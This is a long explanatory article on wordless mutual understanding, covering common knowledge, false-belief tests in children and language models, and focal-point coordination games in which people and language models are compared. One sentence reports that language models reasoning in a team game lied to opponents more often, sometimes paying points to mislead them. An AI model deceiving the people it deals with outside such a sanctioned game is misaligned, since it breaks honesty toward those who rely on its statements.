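# Mutual understanding without words, and whether artificial agents can model it

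## What mutual understanding without words is, and how it is tested

Mutual understanding without words is the everyday ability of two or more people to correctly understand each other's unstated intentions and act together on that understanding. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists study it, mostly through small tasks and games in which talking is impossible or against the rules. Many have also put artificial agents into these tasks to see whether a machine can act as a partner.

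Two people are carrying a sofa through a door without speaking. The man in front walks backwards and cannot see the frame. The woman at the other end sees that the sofa is too wide to go through flat, so she slowly starts to raise one side. He feels the tilt, guesses that the sofa has to go through on its edge, and raises the same side.

Three things happened there, and they don't always occur together. He inferred her intention from the tilt. She was readable because she tilted the sofa early and slowly, where a sudden jerk could just as well have meant that she was losing her grip. And each relied on the other's reading, since she let the weight shift only because she expected him to follow, and he followed only because he took the tilt to be deliberate. A person can read someone who makes no effort to be readable, or be readable to someone who isn't looking. Two people can even read each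 other correctly and still get stuck in the doorway because neither is sure that the other has understood.

As a working definition, two people understand each other when each acts on a correct view of what the other intends, wants or will do, and each can rely on the other to do the same. This excludes luck, such as two strangers in a corridor who both happen to keep left, and cases where only one person reads the other, however well.

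People who coordinate without words may still use signals, such as the tilt, a glance at the door frame or a pause before lifting. Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, reviewed experiments on how people coordinate their actions in space and time, and two of these show how much can depend on such signals. In one, pairs built Lego models, with one person giving instructions and the other assembling. They took longer and made more mistakes when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace, even though the instructor could still talk. In the other, pairs had to keep a circle on top of a dot that turned abruptly at the edges of a screen. One person had only the button for speeding up, and the other had only the button for slowing down. Pairs became as good as a single person with both buttons only when each press made a tone, so that each partner could hear when the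 other had acted. An experimenter who forbids talking therefore still has to consider what the partners can see, hear and feel of one another.

People can also make themselves predictable on purpose. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people who cannot communicate should each do whatever the other will find easiest to predict. *Communication and action predictability* starts from this idea.

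Some languages have a word for all or part of this. The Japanese *ishin-denshin*, roughly "from heart to heart", refers to an unspoken understanding between people. The Korean *nunchi*, literally "eye-measure", refers to the skill of gauging what others feel and want. The first is shared and the second is an individual skill, which is roughly the difference between mutual understanding and reading. People everywhere do both, and having a word for one is no evidence that a language's speakers do it better.

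*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. It is the obvious candidate for how people read each other, though a partial theory of mind may be enough. Sebanz and colleagues point out that children start building castles and playing ball with others at around 12 to 18 months, when their theory of mind is far from complete, and suggest that inferring the goal of an action is enough at that age. A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect each other to follow it, where another would have worked, such as driving on the right. Two drivers who keep to this rule can pass each other safely without reading each other's minds. *Tacit coordination* is the broadest of these terms and means reaching a joint outcome without exchanging messages about it. It can rely on theory of mind, a convention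 or a focal point, which is an option that stands out so much that each party expects the others to choose it.

### Common knowledge and the endless chain

Relying on a partner is harder to define than understanding one. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) illustrate the problem in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* with two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, who climb the same mountain by different routes and have agreed to meet at the top. They have split the gear for the night between their backpacks. Both see bad weather coming, so it would now be safer to meet at the base. The worst outcome is that one goes down while the other waits at the top with half the gear.

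Agnes texts Bertram to meet at the base. The network is patchy, so she asks him to confirm, and he does. Now she knows that he knows. But Bertram can't tell whether his confirmation arrived. If it didn't, Agnes may climb to the top so as not to abandon him, and then he should climb too. She could confirm his confirmation, but then she wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

No number of messages fixes this. If some number did, there would be a smallest such number, *n*. The sender of the *n*th message cannot tell whether it arrived, so for all the sender knows, only *n* − 1 messages got through, which by assumption is too few. The sender should therefore still go to the top, which contradicts the assumption that *n* messages made the base safe.

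The hikers lack *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(A) means "everyone knows A", then A is common knowledge when E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and every further step of the series are true. If the series stops at any step, people have only *shared knowledge* to that depth.

That looks like an impossible demand, since nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis in his book *Convention* (1969), found a way round it. On the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a fact is common knowledge in a group if there is some public state of affairs, a basis, such that

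- everyone knows that the basis holds,
- anyone who knows that it holds can tell that everyone else knows it too, and
- anyone who knows that it holds can infer the fact from it.

The members must also know that they reason alike and share the relevant background, so that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusions. Then the whole chain follows and nobody has to think it through. Lewis wrote of *reasons to believe*: each further link is a belief that a person would be entitled to, whether or not she ever forms it. With the sofa, the basis might be the crunch as it hits the door frame. Both carriers hear it, both know that the other cannot have missed it, and both infer that the sofa won't go through flat. (Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because nothing in his definition guarantees that the thing is known, or even true.)

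Do people actually care about the difference? Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested this with a game about a butcher and a baker. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part over four experiments. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, which paid only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher faced the matching choice. What the researchers varied was how the players learned that hot dogs were paying well that day:

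- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker, who had no idea whether the butcher knew.
- With shared knowledge, the baker also knew that the butcher knew. In a deeper version, the baker knew in addition that the butcher knew that the baker knew.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everybody.

Thomas gave rounded results to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015): about 15% of people tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. A lecture report, the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge, and about 90%. An extra layer of "he knows that I know" seems to have made little difference, while the loudspeaker announcement added some 35 to 40 points.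 People seem to treat public news as a category of its own, as Thomas and colleagues had predicted.

In that game, however, the players learned explicitly who knew what. Outside the laboratory people have to work this out, and Bolander and colleagues found that they do it badly. In their game, the Canteen Dilemma, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, each can lose up to \$9.21 of a \$10 purse in a single round.

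Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to the office, so at 8:50 the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may then have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and goes to the office for that reason. The same argument applies at 8:30 and every earlier time. It is never common knowledge that there is time for coffee, and the only safe strategy is to always go to the office. Two players who did so with full confidence would each have kept \$9.80 after ten rounds.

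The 680 online players kept \$2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Most players very confidently chose the canteen when they arrived early, and switched to the office at around 8:50. The 122 students of artificial intelligence who also played lost less, but they switched at about the same time.

The players may still have chosen sensibly, since going to the canteen at 8:20 is the right choice if one's partner goes there at 8:30. Bolander and colleagues allow that the players either could not tell shared from common knowledge or assumed that their partners couldn't. The follow-up interviews support the first explanation, since players claimed that coordination was guaranteed when it was not.

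De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, offer an account that fits both results. They suggest that people track a few layers of who knows what, and infer the rest when an event is openly witnessed. In one of their two studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. They then judged whether one of the guards had grounds to believe a sentence of the form "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes…", which had 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% agreed that he did. When each had seen it while hidden from the other, 17.5% still agreed, although he had no grounds to believe it. The samples are small (the other study had 60 people and found a weaker effect in the same direction), but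 the results are close to what Lewis described, with an added tendency to assume that an event is public when it isn't.

This is also why the working definition requires reliance but not common knowledge. Two people moving a sofa can have good reason to rely on each other without common knowledge, though they will sometimes be wrong.

### Reading a partner as a calculation

To read a partner is to get from something visible to something invisible, and many formal models of this use *Bayes' rule*. In words: the probability of a guess after an observation is proportional to how probable the guess was beforehand, times how probable the observation would be if the guess were right. In symbols:

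P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the partner and *d* is the partner's observed behavior. P(h) is the *prior*, P(d | h) the *likelihood* and P(h | d) the *posterior*. P(d) is the probability of the observation averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Beyond the door, the woman will take the sofa either left or right, and the man has no idea which, so his prior for left is 0.5. She leans left. He thinks people lean like that 80% of the time when they mean to go left and 20% of the time when they mean to go right. His posterior for left is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. But suppose they have been moving furniture all day and she has gone right nine times out of ten. Then his prior for left is 0.1, and after the same lean his posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18),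 or about 0.31, so he should expect her to go right.

The hard part is explaining where the 80% likelihood comes from. One answer, *inverse planning*, is to ask which goal would make the observed action sensible.

### Agents, and whom they play with

This research uses four kinds of artificial agent. One, the *cognitive model*, is a program that implements a proposed account of how people think, often using Bayes' rule. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) built agents that differed in how many layers of "I think that you think" they computed, and had people play repeated games against them. Participants beat the sophisticated agents when they believed they were playing against another person, but lost to them when they believed they were gambling in a casino. Only the cover story differed, so how people interpret a partner's moves depends partly on whether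 they think they have a partner.

A *reinforcement-learning agent* can start without any theory of its partner. It tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. A *language model* is a large neural network, trained on text and often images, that answers prompts or acts through tools. Its training data covers a vast amount of human behaviour, mostly through writing about it. A *robot* has a body, so weight, timing and the risk of hurting someone matter. Its software can be any of the other kinds of agent.

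An agent's score depends heavily on its partner. In *self-play*, researchers train or test an agent with copies of itself. For example, a sofa-carrying agent might learn during training to jerk the sofa twice to mean "stop". Its copies have the same habit, so they stop, and the pair gets a perfect score. In *cross-play*, researchers pair the agent with one that they trained separately. If two jerks mean "faster" to that agent, the pair runs the sofa into the wall. A large drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score is a sign that the agent relied on habits that only its copies share.

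The goal is instead *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together. Cross-play is an easier way to test this than play with people, but it can mislead because two agents trained by the same method may share quirks that no human has. Two human strangers are always in something like cross-play, though they have a great deal in common from the start.

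A good score by itself doesn't show how the agent got it, so three questions are worth putting to every case.

Researchers can find out what a partner's behaviour reveals by hiding some of it. In the Lego experiment, hiding the workspace made the pairs slower and less accurate. If an agent performs just as well when its partner's movements are hidden, it was not using them.

Frith (2025) argues in *Sharing the World* that people's models of their surroundings are much alike simply because they are models of the same world, and that interacting makes them more alike. People also bring conventions, habits and past dealings with the same partner. In the sofa example these entered as the prior, and someone with a strong enough prior can guess correctly while barely looking at the other person.

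Changing the partner while keeping the rest of the task the same tests whether an agent adapts to its particular partner. An agent that has only learned what people do on average will behave the same way with the new partner. In another experiment that Sebanz and colleagues review, pairs of people lifted planks off a conveyor belt, touching them only at the ends, and at some length they had to switch from lifting alone to lifting together. Pairs with a longer average arm span switched at a longer plank length.

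## Knowing what someone else believes: false-belief tests

People can often predict what a partner will do without thinking about what the partner believes. If Tom needs his keys and they are in the drawer, he will probably go to the drawer. Anyone who knows where the keys are can predict this, even if they have never wondered what Tom knows. This shortcut fails only when Tom is wrong about where the keys are. To test whether a child or a machine tracks other people's beliefs, psychologists therefore use a character whose belief is false.

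Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the *false-belief test* in 1983. In its best-known version, a child watches or hears this story:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back and wants her marble.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers from her own knowledge will say the box. Most three-year-olds give this answer, and most children get it right from about the age of four. Henry Wellman and colleagues found the same shift in a 2001 meta-analysis of many such studies.

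A careful tester also tells a matching story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. Without this control, a child could pass by always naming the first hiding place. Even a child who gets both stories right may be following a rule that doesn't refer to beliefs, such as "people look for a thing where they last saw it". Researchers have long debated how much such a rule differs from a theory of mind in children, and they now debate the same question about language models.

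### Children who are too young to answer

To pass the spoken test, a child has to follow the story, understand the question and hold back the first answer that comes to mind. A two-year-old might understand what Sally believes and still fail at one of these. So researchers looked for tests that need no words.

Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) used this tendency to test 15-month-olds. The infants looked longer when an actor searched for an object somewhere other than where she believed it was, even if her belief was false and the object was really where she searched.

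David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2009) gave toddlers the chance to help a man who was struggling to open a box. He had left a toy in it, but the toy was now in another box. If he hadn't seen the toy being moved, he presumably wanted the toy, and the toddler could help by fetching it from the other box. If he had seen the move, he must have wanted something else from the box he was pulling at, and the toddler could help him open it. The 18-month-olds tended to help in the way that fitted what he had seen. Toddlers can help with a plainly visible goal without considering anyone's beliefs, but the man behaved the same way in both cases, so his behavior alone didn't show what he wanted.

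The largest body of evidence came from *anticipatory looking*, in which the experimenter records where a child looks just before a character acts. In an influential study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), two-year-olds looked at the place where a character wrongly expected to find an object. Results like these persuaded many researchers that children understand false beliefs two years or more before they can talk about them.

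Other laboratories then tried to repeat the looking experiments. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds, and failed again with 78 children in a second study designed only to check the first result. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used the original material to repeat the experiment as closely as they could with 160 two-year-olds. Two of the original authors took part. About half of the children looked to the place where the character was about to act, which is no better than chance.

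In several of these experiments, the children did not look ahead even in the warm-up trials, where nobody had a false belief, as Zimmer points out in a doctoral thesis on early theory of mind that reprints a large replication study. If a child does not anticipate anything, researchers cannot tell from her gaze whose belief she is tracking. Zimmer also cites a 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind, a minority of which were complete successes. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) offer two possible explanations in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* Either there is no robust automatic theory of mind, or there is one and these methods are bad at finding it.

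Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could also pass some of the experiments that worked by tracking only whether a person knows something. A child has reason to expect Sally at the basket in particular only if the child understands that she falsely believes the marble is there, not merely that she doesn't know where it is.

The ManyBabies consortium, in which hundreds of researchers run the same infant experiments in many laboratories, started with the simpler of these two abilities. Its second project brought together researchers who had run the original studies, including Baillargeon, and researchers whose replications had failed. Participants watched a cartoon, described for parents in the University of Copenhagen's *Where will the bear go?*, in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one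 box and then switches to the other. In one version the bear sees all of this, and in the other it is away and returns after the mouse has switched. Then the bear enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer is watching.

The preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Based on the estimates in the full manuscript, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the exit nearest the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it didn't. For toddlers the figures were about 56% and 66%. The toddlers expected the bear to go to the mouse, but more strongly when it didn't know where the mouse was, which is the opposite of what anyone had predicted.

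Other experiments suggest that two-year-olds can tell knowledge from ignorance, so it would be wrong to conclude that they can't. Zimmer thinks a problem with the cartoon is plausible, such as a difference in timing between the two versions or too much for children to keep in mind. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general worry that a long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that larger samples don't help to tell these apart. The study didn't test false beliefs. The consortium plans to do so with the same cartoon, but that will only be worth doing with toddlers once somebody has explained the result for the simpler case.

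Some positive findings remain. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports that when a character tries to help but fails because of a false belief, toddlers judge the character by what it intended. But the early results from looking tests are now weak evidence, while it is well established that children pass the spoken test at around age four.

### Language models and familiar stories

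Language models can take the spoken test in writing. Michal Kosinski (2024) had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorized them. Ackerman (2026) reports in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Six-year-old children solve about as many, according to the review in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on a set of tests that included false beliefs and misdirection.

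But stories with new wording can still follow a familiar pattern. A language model's training data contains many stories about characters who look for things in the wrong place, and probably the published tests too. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed how much this could matter. In one standard task, a woman finds a closed bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn and had no false belief. GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate, the usual answer in such stories.

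GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its mistakes are a poor basis for judging current models, but the method of altering the story still works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions newer experiments in which models apply false-belief reasoning to stories that resemble the classic test but in which the character's belief is true. It suggests that models may use what they have learned about minds only when a text looks like a problem about minds.

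### Stating a belief and using it

If that explanation is right, a model should do well when somebody asks it about a belief and worse when it has to notice for itself that the belief matters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test for exactly this, with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Nothing in the story says that Mary "sees" or "believes" anything. The model then answers three questions:

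- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Someone who knows that Mary can't see into the can should have no trouble with the other two questions. The percentages of correct answers below come from the latest version of the paper. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
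|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The scores far below 50 are the most informative, because guessing can't explain them. GPT-4o judged people's ordinary actions unreasonable about 85% of the time, apparently because it relied on what *it* knew rather than what they knew. "Reasonable" is arguably ambiguous, since buying moldy chips is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows about the mold. But that can't explain the drop in the second column, and Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions much more consistently than the models do.

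Step-by-step reasoning helps less than one would hope. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, its reasoning was that the box held a snake, that safety would be the neighbor's main concern, and that offering to help would risk a bite. It predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. None of its steps accounted for the fact that the neighbor doesn't know about the snake.

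The models did better when Gu and colleagues reminded them of their own answer to the first question by including it in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but it reached only 42.2% on the judgments. So at least some of the failure comes from not recalling the relevant fact when it is needed. A model working with a partner will usually not get such a reminder.

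In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested how much of the gap such help can close in three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what characters knew in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted their behavior in 28.9%. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behavior to 63.2%. Showing it a solved question from a related story raised that accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both should have improved if the example had taught the model to take the character's point of view.

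The size of the gap also depends a lot on the test, and even on the procedure, since Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model on the same stories. Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points in another set of stories, and in a third set, one model did better on questions that required using a mental state than on those that required identifying one. They do not conclude that the models had the knowledge all along, because a reminder or an example adds information as well as drawing out existing knowledge.

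The gap may not be specific to beliefs about minds, either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that move through simple grid worlds and have beliefs only about the grid. Some of their failures seem to come from how they turn available information into a move, not from missing information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds something similar in play against opponents, where models earned less than they would have by choosing the best reply to their own estimates. An agent could therefore read its partner correctly and still be a poor partner, for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

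### Passing the test by acting

Ackerman built a false-belief test in which the model has to act. The model plays a text game set in a room with a teammate and opponents. Objects go into containers and move between them, and players come and go. At the end, one player will have to name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell a player something or ask a player something, or it can pass without losing points.

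When the teammate has to answer, telling her the truth gains half a point overall, whether or not she already believes it. Passing gains a full point if she is already right and nothing if she has a false belief. The model therefore does best if it speaks up only when its teammate is wrong.

In some rounds, an object leaves the container and comes back while the teammate is away. She has missed both moves, but her belief about where the object is remains true, so the rule "whoever missed a move needs to be told" gives the wrong answer. Noticing that the teammate was absent is therefore not enough to answer correctly, which rules out the lean interpretation that has made studies of toddlers so hard to interpret.

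Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose without writing out any reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 performed at chance, while the most recent ones reached human level at judging what other players knew. With written reasoning, even older models did well and the best were almost perfect. Most of the improvement came from withholding unneeded information. Without reasoning, models tended to tell other players things whether or not those players needed to know them. Models that reasoned also lied to opponents more often, in some cases giving up half a point to mislead an opponent who had been right.

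The human comparison rests on ten people whom Ackerman recruited through online groups for AI alignment researchers, so "human level" means the level of a few attentive volunteers. In contrast to Ackerman's results, *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models were close to random, and far behind people, at predicting what characters will do from what they know and at noticing when a character knows something he couldn't know. The two results are hard to reconcile, though Ackerman's rules state that information matters and what the player must give up to get it, which may act as a constant reminder.

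### A model of minds, or familiar material?

Both sides of this dispute can accept that the models pass false-belief tests. One side thinks a system that has learned to predict so much human writing may well have learned to represent what people believe, because beliefs explain what the people in the texts do. Skeptics answer that it may instead have learned many small regularities, each tied to a type of story, which together look like understanding as long as the stories are familiar.

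The skeptics' case is strongest when a model keeps giving the false-belief answer after a small change to the story makes the belief true, as with the transparent bag. Poor results whenever a test takes an unfamiliar form would also support them. The other side can point to success in a new kind of task where the belief has to guide a choice, and to mistakes that fit belief tracking. A model that keeps track of who believes what should find the task harder when the story adds changes of belief, but not when it adds irrelevant events.

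Ackerman checked this with the models that had succeeded without written reasoning. Adding events had no consistent effect on their scores, but adding changes in what the players knew or believed lowered the scores. Memorized stories can hardly explain this pattern, which is the best evidence so far that some recent models track beliefs, at least in this game.

Another of Ackerman's results is harder to explain if the models apply a general idea of what it takes to know something. In some rounds, the model itself has to say what is in the container after leaving the room while others stayed behind, so it should ask its teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did clearly better than chance at this, including those that could tell when a teammate's knowledge was out of date. People found it equally easy to judge their own knowledge and a teammate's. Several recent models also succeeded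 with written reasoning, so they can apply the idea to themselves, but they seem to need to write out the steps.

For acting together, it matters more whether a model uses what it can infer without being prompted than which side is right about its inner workings, and results on unprompted use are still uneven. But even a perfect score would cover only one direction of mutual understanding. The child or the model watches Sally and says where she will look. They also get to help in Buttelmann's experiment and Ackerman's game, but the man only has to take the toy, and the teammate only has to read a plain message. Sally never has to work out what the child believes, and she doesn't rely on the child for anything.

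## Matching a stranger's choice without talking

Two strangers have to meet in New York City tomorrow. Nobody has told them where or when, and they can't contact each other. Thomas Schelling put this problem to people in the 1950s and discussed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the American Economic Association's *Testing one of the Nobel laureate's biggest ideas*, many of his students said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

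Each stranger has to predict the choice of someone who is also trying to predict theirs. Neither can use the other's behavior as a clue, because they won't see each other until both have chosen.

Schelling explained why the clock was popular in an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He had been teaching at Yale at a time when most male students in New England went to men's colleges and most female students to women's colleges. Couples needed somewhere to meet, and the clock was a usual place. It was a focal point for those students, but New York taxi drivers might have agreed just as well on somewhere else.

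### A hundred equally good solutions

A simpler version of the problem shows why standard game theory doesn't help. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if they choose the same one. If they choose at random, they have a 1% chance of winning.

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If both players choose 37, neither gains by switching, so that is an equilibrium. The same is true if they both choose any other number. The game therefore has 100 equilibria, all with the same prize, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

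Thinking harder doesn't help either. Each player should choose 1 if the other will, but that gives neither a reason to choose it. In practice people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. These numbers stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Replacing the numbers with a hundred meaningless squiggles would make the game much harder to win without changing it mathematically.

Some theorists have therefore argued that choosing a focal point isn't rationally justified, however well it works. Colman (1997) replies in *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games* with a psychological explanation of why people do it and a justification that holds only under certain conditions.

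### Picking, guessing and coordinating

If most people like roses best, two strangers asked to name a flower will often match by accident. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) therefore compared people who could answer as they liked with people who were rewarded for matching an unseen partner. Asked to write down any year, the first group gave scattered answers, while most of the second group wrote the current year.

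Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two further experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Participants chose from short lists, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, under one of three instructions:

- *Pick*: choose any option.
- *Guess*: guess what another participant chose.
- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as a partner who is also trying to match.

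The *coordination index* measures how well a group does. It is the chance that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If *n* people take part and n₁ of them choose the first option, n₂ the second and so on, then

CI = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. Both people chose the first option in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws, and both chose the second in 3 × 2 = 6. Only one person chose the third option, so it adds no matches. The index is (30 + 6)/90 = 0.4.

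A score of 0.4 is poor with two options and good with ten, so researchers also multiply the index by the number of options. With three options, 0.4 becomes 1.2. On this *normalized* scale, random choice scores about 1 however long the list is, and perfect agreement scores the number of options.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the normalized index for people in Amsterdam averaged 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. People who were only picking agreed little more often than chance would predict, while those trying to match agreed much more often.

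### What will he pick, or what should we pick?

According to *cognitive hierarchy theory*, people match each other's choices by reasoning in layers. A player at the bottom layer picks whatever comes to mind. A player one layer up predicts that pick and chooses the same thing. A player on the next layer responds to a mix of the players below, and so on. Choices at every layer ultimately depend on what people would pick if they weren't thinking about anyone else.

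In *team reasoning*, each person instead asks which rule would serve them both if both followed it. Suppose the options are four lovely beach resorts and one dull industrial town. People picking for themselves will choose a resort, and people guessing what a picker chose will name one too. But there is only one town, so two people who follow the rule "choose the odd one out" will both choose the town, even though neither would want to go there or expect a picker to choose it.

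If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, then, people who are trying to coordinate should mostly choose what people who are guessing choose, but the two groups can give quite different answers if people reason as a team.

Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in their Amsterdam experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in their Nottingham experiment. The averages show the same split. In Amsterdam, most of the improvement came between guessing and coordinating, so the coordinators were doing something the guessers weren't. In Nottingham, most of it came between picking and guessing, and guessers and coordinators often had the same favorite, such as Saturday night from the list of times.

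Perhaps people can reason in either way, and the list determines which comes naturally. But *Focal Points Revisited (2017)* says it is still not firmly established how people coordinate, and tests a simpler account in which players give the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. If one option pays more than the rest, two players who reason like this will both choose it, and an observer will see what looks like teamwork.

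In all these games the partners want the same thing. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2008 how fragile focal points become when partners' interests differ. In one of their games, people in Chicago chose between the famous Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T building. When both buildings paid the same, most people chose the tower. When one building paid slightly more to one player and the other building slightly more to the other player, pairs matched much less often, although Schelling had expected the need to agree to override such conflicts. Even a tiny difference in pay gives players something to think about besides fame. A player might choose the building that favors her, give way to her partner, or expect him to give way to her.

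### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 language models the 14 questions from each city. They asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. Their main analysis covers seven models that anyone can download, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

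Here are the normalized indices for people and for the larger Llama and Qwen models, with no advice added to the prompt. Each family's figures pool its models' answers.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
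| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models score higher than people almost everywhere, and most of all at picking. A high score at picking shows only that the models' answers varied little, because nobody who picks is trying to match anyone.

Asking people to coordinate rather than pick raised the index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the largest rise for either model family was 0.29. People seem to set their own tastes aside when they need to match somebody, whereas the models agreed about as much whether or not they had a reason to.

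The table also flatters the models by keeping the families apart. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss, the models still held their own in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. Two families can each agree internally and still disagree with each other. (Aharon and colleagues also write that people stay ahead in Nottingham within a single family, which doesn't fit their own averages for Llama.)

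### Florida, Ontario and the prime number

The largest gaps between people and models were on three of the Nottingham questions. On the list of times, people who had to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who guessed or coordinated mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. The third offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who coordinated overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, meaning two of them would match 87% of the time. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.8 they scored when they were only picking.

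Some of the models' choices follow a logic that few people would think of. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who guessed mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

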